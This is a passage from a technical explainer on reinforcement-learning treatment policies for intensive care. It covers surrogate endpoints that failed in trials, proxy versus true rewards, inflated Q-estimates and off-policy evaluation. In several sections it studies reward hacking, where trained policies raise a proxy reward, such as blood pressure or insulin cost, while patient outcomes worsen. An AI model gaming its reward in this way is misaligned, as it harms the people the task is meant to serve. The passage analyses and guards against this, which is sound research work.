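Reducing the bonus to 0.04 per step would fix the example above, because B would then total 8.92 and A would be ahead. Changing the weight is less useful when a treatment can improve the measurement without improving survival, because a bonus of any size would still reward that treatment.

Medical researchers faced this problem with surrogate endpoints long before reinforcement learning researchers did. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner or is easier to record. Several surrogates seemed convincing until researchers counted deaths in randomized trials.

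**Heart rhythm.** After a heart attack, patients who have many extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide and encainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had had a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats a study drug had already suppressed, so they knew the drugs improved the surrogate measure in these patients. Over an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991). The risk of death from a rhythm disturbance, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as high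 on the drugs as on placebo.

The extra beats predicted death, but they may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart. If so, suppressing them left the damage in place and added the drugs' own harm. The investigators could not establish the exact mechanism.

In septic shock, the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. The first results were good. Bakker, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*, reported that an infusion of up to 72 hours can help resolve shock. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor* found that the drug affected the circulation and found no substantial harm.

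The main outcome of the larger trial that followed was survival at 28 days. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (2004) describes the trial, which included 797 patients in 124 intensive care units. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. Of the 439 patients given the drug, 259 died, compared with 174 of the 358 given placebo, and the trial ended early after a safety board review. A rule that sets the dose from the patient's current blood pressure is a treatment policy, so this trial in effect compared two policies.

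Much of the difference in side effects between the groups came from the heart and circulation, including reduced output from the heart. Blood pressure is roughly the flow from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels, so it can rise while flow falls. If a drug raises the woman's resistance by half and her heart's output drops by a fifth, her pressure goes from 58 to

58 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 70 mmHg

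The patient's blood pressure is now above the target, but her organs receive 20% less blood. This would count as a success under a reward based on pressure alone.

The trial's death rates also provide a check on the blood pressure reward that Drudi and colleagues used. The drug group had 10.4 more deaths per 100 patients, which lowers the average reward by 20.8 points per patient when survival earns +100 and death −100. If the drug spared the average patient three steps at 58 mmHg, at 7 points each, it would gain 21 points and score slightly better than placebo despite the extra deaths.

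Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, and those with higher levels die more often. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients*, the 2009 report of the NICE-SUGAR trial, tested whether insulin should be used to lower glucose to normal. The investigators randomly assigned 6,104 patients to a target of 81 to 108 mg per decilitre or to one of 180 or less. By day 90, 829 of 3,010 patients had died under the tighter target and 751 of 3,012 under the looser one, or one extra death for every 38 patients given the tighter target. The tighter target also caused more episodes of low blood glucose. Patients who had these episodes were more likely to die, but the investigators could not prove that the episodes caused the deaths.

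**Oxygen in the blood.** The fourth trial showed the reverse pattern, with a worse surrogate but better survival. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflammation fills parts of the lungs with fluid and oxygen levels fall. Large breaths from a ventilator open more of the lung and raise oxygen levels, but they can also overstretch and injure it. In 2000 the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, reported a trial of 861 patients that compared breaths of 12 mL and 6 mL per kg of predicted body weight. Patients given the smaller breaths had worse oxygenation over the first few days. Yet 31.0% of them died before they could go home breathing on their own, compared with 39.8% of those given the larger breaths.

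Small breaths also clear less carbon dioxide. Roggeveen and colleagues used a reward between steps that was based on oxygen uptake and carbon dioxide clearance. A reward like this would have favoured large breaths in those first days if the policy had controlled breath size.

| Trial | Measurement | Deaths in the group whose treatment favoured the measurement | Deaths in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
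| CAST | Extra heartbeats | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| 546C88 | Blood pressure | 259 of 439 (59%) | 174 of 358 (49%) |
| NICE-SUGAR | Blood glucose | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |
| ARDS Network | Oxygen in the blood | 39.8% of 429 | 31.0% of 432 |

Because the trials were randomized, confounding by indication can't explain these gaps. The exact size of the gaps is less certain, because every trial here except NICE-SUGAR stopped early, and stopping early tends to inflate the measured difference. These four trials are famous because the surrogate failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often surrogates fail.

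### When a surrogate is good enough

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard test in 1989. In his definition, a measurement is a valid surrogate for a treatment if testing whether the treatment changes the measurement is also a valid way to test whether it changes the outcome. Statisticians usually break this into four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
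3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

For deaths, the fourth condition is

P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Most arguments for a clinical reward rely on the third condition, but a made-up example shows why that condition is not enough. Suppose 30% of patients die if their blood pressure reaches the target and 60% die if it doesn't. A new drug raises the share who reach the target from 50% to 80%. In one version of the example, the drug affects survival only through blood pressure. In the other, it also strains the heart, which adds 12 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

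| | Reach the target | Miss the target | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 50% of patients, of whom 30% die | 50% of patients, of whom 60% die | 45% die |
| Drug that works only through pressure | 80% of patients, of whom 30% die | 20% of patients, of whom 60% die | 36% die |
| Drug that also strains the heart | 80% of patients, of whom 42% die | 20% of patients, of whom 72% die | 48% die |

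With the harmful drug, the death rate is still 30 percentage points lower among patients who reach the target than among those who miss it, the same gap as before. A researcher who looked only at the treated patients would conclude that blood pressure was an excellent predictor of survival. The harm appears only when treated patients are compared with untreated ones. Overall, 48% of treated patients die, compared with 45% of untreated patients. Among patients who reach the target, 42% of the treated die, compared with 30% of the untreated.

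The conditions are hard to use. The second requires data on deaths from a trial, so nobody can validate a surrogate from the surrogate alone. The fourth requires that there be no difference, and a small trial may fail to detect one that exists. Testing it also means comparing patients by a measurement taken after treatment began, which undoes some of the benefit of randomization. For example, patients who reach the pressure target on placebo may have been less ill to begin with than those who needed the drug to reach it.

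For these reasons statisticians now prefer to check across many trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Lower blood pressure passes this test in the long-term treatment of hypertension, where trials of several kinds of drug have shown fewer strokes, and regulators accept it as a surrogate for that use. The 546C88 trial shows that the same measurement can fail in septic shock. Both the validity of a surrogate and its failures are specific to particular treatments and patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied the CAST result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

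A learned policy is a harder case than a new drug. A drug company usually tests one treatment that somebody had a reason to believe in, whereas the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest return. With 25 dose combinations at each of 13 steps, there are more than a billion billion possible courses of treatment. If some doses improve the measurement in a way that does nothing for survival, the search will tend to favour them. The evidence that the measurement predicts survival comes from patients whose doctors were not trying to maximize that measurement.

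### Insulin policies trained on one goal and judged by another

Researchers can measure this effect safely in a simulator, but not on patients. In a simulator, they can compute both the training reward, which they call the proxy reward, and the goal it was supposed to serve, which they call the true reward. Pan and colleagues used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses how much insulin to give.

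In one study, researchers trained a policy to minimize a standard measure of the health risk from abnormal glucose, but took the cost of treatment as the true goal because a patient with little money may choose the cheapest treatment over the safest one. They priced an emergency visit for low blood glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Policies with larger neural networks reduced the health risk more than those with smaller networks, but they used more insulin and cost more overall. At those prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger policies must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

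This result is medically odd, because low blood glucose is usually caused by too much insulin. A likely explanation is that the risk measure also penalizes high glucose, which more insulin would reduce. If so, the price of a visit for low glucose is a poor way to convert the health gain into money.

The insulin task was one of nine cases in which Pan and colleagues paired a faulty proxy with a true reward. The others involved traffic, pandemic rules and a video game. In five of the nine, including insulin, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In most cases, the two rewards were still positively correlated across runs of the same policy. A better algorithm can therefore make a faulty reward more harmful, even when the two rewards are positively correlated.

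Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their policy trained on the cost of treatment, and they judged it by health risk. They started from a base policy that imitates a standard insulin controller. Under that policy cost and health were correlated, so cost looked like a reasonable proxy. The scores below are medians over five training runs, and a score closer to zero means better health:

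| Insulin policy | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, but kept close to the base policy | −47.6 |
| Trained on health risk itself | −43.4 |

Training on cost made the health score about eight times as bad. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking. They define it as training on a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earned. Policy B in the example above also fits this definition if policy A is the doctors' practice and the reward correlates with survival under policy A.

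### Whose goal counts as the true one?

Health risk is the proxy in the first experiment and the true goal in the second. Pan and colleagues are inconsistent even within their own paper. Their summary of the tasks gives the objective as minimizing health risk, but their text treats expected cost as the true reward. The simulator computes how much insulin the patient receives and how her glucose changes, but the researchers decide which measure to treat as the true goal.

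The two choices serve different people. A patient who pays for her own insulin may care about both numbers. An insurer might prefer a policy that saves money this year, even if it harms the patient after she has changed insurers. A hospital that rewards short stays faces the same choice. The experiments show that training on one goal can damage another, but not which goal a policy ought to serve. Anyone who calls a reward "misspecified" is therefore taking a position on whose interests it should represent, and researchers should name those people before reporting that a policy did well.

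### Staying close to a known policy

The third row of the table shows a partial remedy. The policy still trains on cost but is penalized for departing from the base policy. This closed about 86% of the gap in health between the base policy and the one trained on health risk. That figure is optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best health score, a choice a designer could not make without measuring the true goal.

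The penalty's measure of distance from the base policy made a large difference. The most familiar method compares the doses that the two policies would choose in the same state. In the insulin task, its two versions scored −73.4 and −74.8, no better than the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks almost identical to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The better method detects this drift because it compares how often each combination of state and dose occurs over the whole course of treatment.

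The same could happen in sepsis. A policy that gives each patient a little more fluid at every step than doctors do would closely match the doctors' individual decisions, yet its patients could accumulate far more fluid than almost anyone in the records.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out how much a policy can safely gain from a proxy. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Let D be the distance between the two policies, measured by how often each combination of state and dose occurs (a quantity called the chi-squared divergence). With both gains in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

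c × G − √(1 − c²) × √(D − G²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If D is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If D is 2, the lower bound is −0.2, so the true reward might have fallen. The same gain in proxy reward can be safe or unsafe depending on how far the policy moved from the base policy to get it. If the policy reaches combinations of state and dose that never occur under the base policy, the guarantee no longer holds, because the correlation does not cover them.

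In both methods, the designer trains the policy on the proxy reward and limits the resulting harm. This makes sense when the base policy is already good, but it also keeps the new policy close to current practice, including its mistakes.

### Repairing the reward itself

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward instead. They assume that a designer's first attempt is mostly right and needs correction in only a few places. Their method repeats four steps:

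1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy, and pair up the resulting courses of treatment.
3. Ask a judge which course in each pair is better.
4. Use the answers to learn a correction, and add it to the original reward.

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step. It is trained on the comparisons using the same Bradley–Terry model that Tan and colleagues used for discharge summaries, plus two penalties. The first keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The second keeps it near zero for the better course in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. The method therefore tends to reduce the reward for bad treatment without changing the reward for good treatment.

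In the insulin task, the original reward was again based on cost, while the true goal was health. This was a difficult test because a cost-based reward scores good treatment too low as well as bad treatment too high. The method still led to better health than every alternative Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from scratch.

Two details limit what this means for patients. The judge was a formula that calculated its answers from the health measure, with some random error. Each round of the insulin task also used 1,521 comparisons between stretches of treatment up to a week long, far more than most doctors would have time to make. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the policy's health score got worse. They recommend training for no longer than the repair process did, which suggests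 that the repaired reward still had faults that longer training could exploit.

The repaired reward serves the judge's goal, so an insurer's answers would have moved it towards cutting costs. A judge who cares only about survival can reveal the fault only by comparing patients with the same outcome. In the example of policies A and B, a survivor always earns at least 15 and a patient who dies never earns more than −14.35, so the reward already ranks every survivor above every patient who dies. Between two survivors, it favours the one with the steadier blood pressure by up to 0.65 points, while the judge has no preference.

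## What does a rising return curve show, and what does it hide?

Papers on learned policies often plot return against training time, and the line usually rises. Even when the reward is survival itself, a rising line need not mean fewer deaths, partly because papers plot three different quantities as "return":

| Curve | Where each point comes from | What a rise establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator return | Researchers run the policy on simulated patients and average the returns | The policy does better in that simulator |
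| Direct Q-estimate | Researchers average the algorithm's own predictions for patients at the start of treatment | The algorithm predicts a higher return for its policy |
| Retrospective estimate | Researchers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and evaluate each on recorded patients | The policy looks better on those records, provided the evaluation method's assumptions hold |

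### Survival in a simulator

The simulator curve is the easiest to interpret. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulator from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The simulator has 716 states and the usual 25 dose combinations. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so an average return of 0.86 means 86% of simulated patients survive. The doctors' policy scores 0.78 and the best possible policy scores 0.88. Five common algorithms levelled off between 0.79 and 0.86, after 105,000 to 387,000 simulated patients.

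These curves measure survival directly, but only in the simulator, which inherits any errors from sorting the records into four-hour blocks. The simulator also allows a treatment in a given state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered this threshold to 5, the one used for the AI Clinician, the best possible simulated survival rate rose to 96% and an algorithm called PPO reached 95%, compared with 77% for the patients in the records. The researchers suspect that the policies exploited rare treatments that had turned out well by chance.

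Suppose a drug saves 77% of patients. The probability that everyone who received it survived is 21% if there were six patients and 0.4% if there were 21. If all six survived, a simulator built from their data would give the drug a 100% survival rate, and an algorithm that trains in it for long enough will learn to choose that drug.

An average return can also hide harm. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulated long-term care for eight invented diseases and counted adverse events separately from reward. An algorithm called DQN earned more reward than one called IQL, but its patients had more adverse events.

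### Converting a return into a death rate

Most sepsis studies discount later rewards, so readers have to work backwards from the return to the death rate. For a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, Gottesman and colleagues give the approximation

V ≈ γᵀ × (100(1 − m) − 100m)

where m is the share of patients who die and T is the average number of steps. For the doctors' policy in the earlier example (γ = 0.95, 13 steps, 21% deaths), this is 0.513 × (79 − 21), or about 30.

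The same formula can show when an estimate is implausibly high. Gottesman and colleagues also fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment, used it to estimate the value of a learned policy, and discuss estimates of 50 and 70. If nobody died and stays still averaged 13 steps, the value would be 51, so an estimate of 50 implies almost no deaths. An estimate of 70 implies no deaths and much shorter stays. The paper puts those stays at under six steps, although the formula gives just under seven.

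The return can even rise while more patients die:

| Share who die | Average stay | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 steps | 30 |
| 25% | 8 steps | 33 |
| 0% | 13 steps | 51 |
| 0% | 7 steps | 70 |

From the first row to the second, the return rises by 3 points because stays are shorter, but deaths also rise by 40 per 1,000 patients. With 8-step stays, the death rate could reach 27.5% before the return fell back to its starting level.

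The approximation uses one average stay for everyone, but patients who survive and patients who die may stay for different lengths of time. If survivors leave after 8 steps and patients who die last for 13, a 25% death rate gives a value of 37 instead of 33. A policy that discharges survivors quickly and prolongs dying therefore gets a higher value at the same death rate.

Removing the discount during evaluation solves this problem. The value then falls from 58 to 50 when the death rate rises from 21% to 25%, regardless of length of stay. Choudhary and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 to put survival ahead of speed. Researchers who care about shorter stays can plot length of stay separately.

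### Why the algorithm's own estimate rises

The direct Q-estimate often rises at first because many algorithms start with every Q at zero, not because treatment has improved. If the only reward comes at the end of a 13-step stay, it takes about 13 passes through the records for that reward to reach the estimate for the first step. The curve would climb from 0 to about 30 even if the policy copied the doctors exactly.

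The return curve can keep climbing past the true value because the learning rule relies on the highest Q value in the next state. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) explains that these Q values are noisy, so the highest tends to be too high. Suppose all 25 dose combinations in a state have a true value of 58, which corresponds to a 21% death rate without discounting. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the 25 will average about 78. That corresponds to an 11% death rate, although no dose is better than any other. The learning rule then passes this inflated value back to the previous step, where the algorithm again picks the highest.

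The errors are largest for treatments that doctors rarely gave. With a reward of ±100 and a 21% death rate, the standard error of an average is about 4 points for 400 patients and about 41 for 4 patients, so the highest estimate often belongs to a treatment that almost nobody received. In the stroke data that Rhee analysed, direct Q-estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

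FQE avoids one source of this inflation. It fits a new model of the return for a policy that stays fixed, and moves each estimate towards

r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum averages Q over the actions the policy would take, so the calculation involves no search for the highest estimate. But if the policy favours rare treatments, FQE's estimates of their effects are still guesses based on little data.

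For example, Kondrup and colleagues trained ventilator policies with a reward of 1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death, so no policy could have a value above 1. Yet the average FQE estimate for one of their policies exceeded 1, and the excess was larger among patients with unusual measurements. That policy was trained with double deep Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the action and another to rate it, to reduce overestimation. The policy often chose breaths above 15 mL per kg, which doctors rarely used. Even the larger breaths in the ARDS Network trial, which led to more deaths, were only 12 mL per kg. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the training algorithm, but the impossible values came from FQE, so the separate evaluation was inflated too.

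They also trained a policy with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for all treatments during training and raises those for the treatments that doctors gave. Its average estimate stayed below 1, and most of the breaths it recommended were between 5 and 7.5 mL per kg. The breath sizes are reassuring, but the average estimate could still be too high even though it is within the possible range.

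### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

Inflated estimates can change who gets treated. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no similar patients who went untreated, so there was little evidence to correct an inflated estimate of how well patients would do without treatment.

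For example, suppose 400 very sick patients received high doses and half of them died, which gives that treatment a value of 0. Another four patients with the same recorded state went untreated, perhaps because they looked better at the bedside than their scores suggested, and three of them survived. The algorithm therefore assigns a value of 50 to leaving such patients untreated, and recommends it. If 80% of them would die untreated, the true value is −60. The algorithm's estimate for these patients has risen by 50 points, but its policy would cause 30 more deaths per 100 patients than high doses would.

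A policy can also treat too much. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options. A table of recommended doses by severity would reveal both problems, which a plot of average return would hide.

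### Which score picks the best policy?

Researchers usually train many policies and have to choose one. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well different scores guide that choice. They used a sepsis simulator with eight possible treatments, which are the combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator, each on or off. They generated 10,000 courses of treatment for training and another 10,000 for evaluation, then trained 96 policies that differed in network size, learning rate and training length. Because they knew the simulator's exact probabilities, they could compute the true value of every policy and compare it with each score.

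The rank correlation between a score and the true value is 1 if both put the policies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| Score | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 |
| Model of patients fitted to the records | 0.66 |
| Combination of WIS and FQE | 0.64 |
| Direct Q-estimate | below 0.3 |
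| Training error | below 0.3 |

WIS gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy. The training error is the gap between each Q and the target that the learning rule moves it towards. The direct Q-estimate and the training error are popular in training plots because they require no extra computation, yet they were the worst guides to policy quality. Even the best of the ten policies with the highest direct Q-estimates fell well short of the best policy available. Tang and Wiens had also capped training values at the highest possible return, so a direct estimate can rank policies badly even when it stays within the possible range.

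A method can rank policies well and still estimate their death rates poorly. The fitted model scored nearly every policy close to 0, which was too low, but ranked them in a reasonable order. WIS scores were spread over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even among policies whose true value was positive.

FQE takes far more computing time than WIS because it must fit new models for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using WIS to make a shortlist and FQE to choose from it. With a shortlist of 24, this method picked policies at least as good as those picked by FQE alone.

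The test was easier than real medicine. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the records covered every option well, and the algorithm had data on everything that affected the patient. When Tang and Wiens used nearly optimal treatment instead, which covers fewer options, the selected policies were slightly worse.

Later tests under harder conditions have been less encouraging. Hargrave and colleagues hid the true state of the disease from the algorithms, which saw only symptoms and past treatments. They compared estimates from five common retrospective methods with the policies' actual returns on simulated patients, and concluded that these methods can't be trusted to predict performance, even with 131,072 recorded courses of treatment for each disease, many more than most sepsis studies have. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records, in which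 rankings changed with the evaluation method and the set-up of the problem, and random policies sometimes came out best.

Missing information can reverse a comparison between policies. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a sepsis simulation in which the evaluation data omitted which patients had diabetes. The new policy was worse than the doctors' (a true value of −2.275 against −1.799), but a standard method that did not account for the missing information rated it better every time. Data from more patients would not have fixed this, because the error was systematic.

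### How to read a published training plot

Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, published an unusually full set of training curves. Their policy chooses a daily dose of corticosteroids, drugs that dampen inflammation, for patients with sepsis. The records cover 3,051 intensive-care admissions in Amsterdam, and the reward depends on death in intensive care. The curves run over about 250 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training records:

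| Curve | Start of training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 1 | 0.044 |
| Agreement with doctors | 22% | 63% |
| Days on which the policy withholds steroids | about 20% | 65% |
| 95% lower bound on the policy's reward | below the doctors' average | above the doctors' average after 200 epochs |
| Normalized expected mortality | higher | below 0.7 |

The falling error shows that training has stabilized. It is weak evidence of whether the policy is good, since Tang and Wiens found that ranking policies by a similar error worked poorly.

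An algorithm could achieve much of the rise in agreement without learning medicine, by never giving steroids. With five dose levels, random choices agree with doctors about 20% of the time. Doctors gave no steroids on 55% of days, so never giving them would produce 55% agreement. The trained policy reached 63%, only 8 points more. On the separate test patients, it reached 59%, compared with 52% for never giving steroids.

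The move towards withholding steroids deserves the most attention, because steroids look harmful in the records when doctors give them mainly to the sickest patients. Bologheanu and colleagues expected this to bias the policy towards no treatment. The policy differed most from the doctors in septic shock, which is consistent with that bias. Withholding steroids is still easier to defend than withholding all treatment from a patient in deep shock, because trials disagree about whether steroids improve survival. The policy might be right, but the training curves don't show whether its decisions are good or result from the bias.

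The strongest evidence in the plot is the lower bound, a retrospective estimate with a margin for statistical error. A policy's true reward should exceed it with 95% confidence if the policy was chosen in advance, but Bologheanu and colleagues used the same estimate to select their best model. Picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upward, just as picking the highest Q does. If 20 equally good policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still more than 5%. The margin also does not account for confounding.

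Normalized mortality is a ratio, so the death rate that 0.7 represents depends on the denominator. If the denominator is the death rate in the whole cohort (715 of 3,051 admissions, or 23.4%), then 0.7 corresponds to a death rate of about 16%, not 70%.

Bologheanu and colleagues also compared deaths on the test patients according to whether the doctors' dose matched the policy's. They counted days in intensive care that belonged to patients who later died there, so a patient who died after 20 days counts twenty times:

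| Policy's recommendation | Doctors agreed | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold steroids | 25.85% | 32.22% |
| Give steroids | 33.02% | 34.27% |
| All days | 22.38% | 28.33% |

These figures can't all be right if they count the same days. An overall rate must lie between the rates of the two groups that make it up, yet 22.38% is lower than both 25.85% and 33.02%, and the other column has the same problem. Even with corrected numbers, confounding could explain the pattern in the top row, because when the policy withholds steroids and the doctors agree, the doctors have usually judged the patient to be less ill.

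## How is a death rate estimated for a policy no patient has received?

Researchers can estimate a new policy's death rate from recorded patients in several ways. They can give more weight to patients whose doctors chose the policy's doses (importance sampling), fit a model of how patients would do under the policy (fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE), or combine the two (doubly robust estimation). They can also use a return–mortality curve to convert an estimated return into a death rate. All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival.

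### Weighting the patients who match

Importance sampling compares how likely a patient's recorded doses were under the new policy π and under the clinicians' policy, written μ. Her weight is the product of these ratios over all her steps:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/μ(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × …

If D is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor, the estimated death rate over n patients is

(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ) / n

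The earlier example of 200 patients and one vasopressor decision shows how this works. Suppose the new policy gives everyone the drug. Doctors gave it to 20 of the 100 less sick patients and 80 of the 100 sicker ones:

| | Treated patients | Weight of each | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 20, of whom 2 died | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Sicker | 80, of whom 48 died | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 60 |

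The estimate is 70 deaths in 200, or 35%, which is the correct answer in that example. A simple count of the treated patients would have given 50%.

The method works only if, in every state, doctors sometimes gave each dose the policy would choose there. It also requires the probability that doctors would choose each dose, which hospitals don't record. Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting choices in each state or by training a model to predict the doctors' choice. Small errors in the estimates multiply over successive steps. If doctors choose a dose 50% of the time and the model's estimate is 45%, each step where the doctor's dose matches the policy's makes the weight 11% too large, and after 13 such steps it is almost four times too large.

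Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as biased but consistent, meaning the bias disappears as the number of records grows. In return, the estimate varies less from sample to sample and stays between 0% and 100%.

### One matching record in 8,192

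Most learned policies pick a single dose in each state, so a patient whose doctors gave a different dose even once gets a weight of zero. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, a 13-step record has a 1 in 8,192 (2¹³) chance of matching the policy at every step, and a record that does match gets a weight of 8,192.

Among 3,855 patients with 13-step records, the chance that none matches the policy is 62%. If none matches, the basic formula gives a death rate of 0%, and WIS is undefined because it divides by zero. If exactly one patient matches and that patient died, the basic formula gives 8,192 / 3,855, a death rate of 212%, while WIS gives 100%. If that patient survived, both give 0%.

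Gottesman and colleagues found nearly this situation in their sepsis records. They randomly split the cohort into training and test patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from the training patients and evaluating it on the test patients. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole cohort, because doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

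The basic estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) hides this symptom by keeping the estimate within the range, but the estimate still depends on the same few patients.

Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. The more common definition also takes account of how unequal the weights are:

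effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is 25 when all 25 patients have equal weights. But if doctors agree with the policy half the time, and 24 of the patients stayed for 3 steps while one stayed for 13, the weights are 8 for each short stay and 8,192 for the long one. The effective sample size is then 1.05, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome.

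Even 25 equally weighted patients are too few. With a death rate of 21%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take an effective sample size of about 1,600.

One remedy is to evaluate a softened policy, which gives the recommended dose most of the time and other doses occasionally. Tang and Wiens describe a common rule of thumb that gives the other doses a total probability of 0.01. A patient whose doctors departed from the recommendation once then keeps a small weight. In their simulator, 0.1 worked best for choosing among policies. But at 0.1, a softened policy departs from its recommendations at least once in 75% of 13-step courses, so the estimated death rate is for a noticeably different treatment. Sun and Tang instead soften the policy towards the doctors' own probabilities of choosing each dose. They then shortlist only policies that no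 other candidate beats on both estimated value and effective sample size.

A probabilistic policy can have the same problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), even a model trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46 on 500 test patients. Small disagreements with doctors compound over a stay. If the ratio at each step averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective sample size falls to about 5% of the patients after 13 steps.

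### Why never treating looked best

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluid or a vasopressor. With a weighted form of importance sampling, this policy appeared to outperform the doctors, the learned policy and a policy of random doses.

Only patients who received neither treatment at any step count towards this estimate, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when they are not very ill. The weights should correct for this by giving a very large weight to any very sick patient who went untreated, but the data may contain no such patient.

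The 200-patient example shows what goes wrong. Doctors withheld the drug from 80% of the less sick patients and 20% of the sicker ones. With a single decision, weighting works and gives the correct death rate for never treating, 45%. Now suppose doctors make the same choice at each of 13 steps, with the same probabilities:

| | Chance of no drug at any of 13 steps | Death rate if never treated |
|---|---|---|
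| Less sick | 1 in 18 | 15% |
| Sicker | 1 in 1.2 billion | 75% |

No hospital database will contain a sicker patient who was never treated, so weighted importance sampling (WIS) averages only over less sick patients and estimates a death rate of 15% for a policy of never treating. The true rate under that policy is 45%, compared with 38.5% under the doctors' own treatment. The estimate therefore suggests that never treating would prevent more than half of the deaths that occurred under the doctors, when it would actually lead to more deaths.

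### Fitting a model of what would have happened

FQE avoids the matching problem by using every recorded step, including those from patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy elsewhere. Researchers follow this procedure:

1. Start with a model that predicts Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, use the current model to compute the FQE target described earlier, which is the reward plus the discounted average Q of the doses the policy would choose next.
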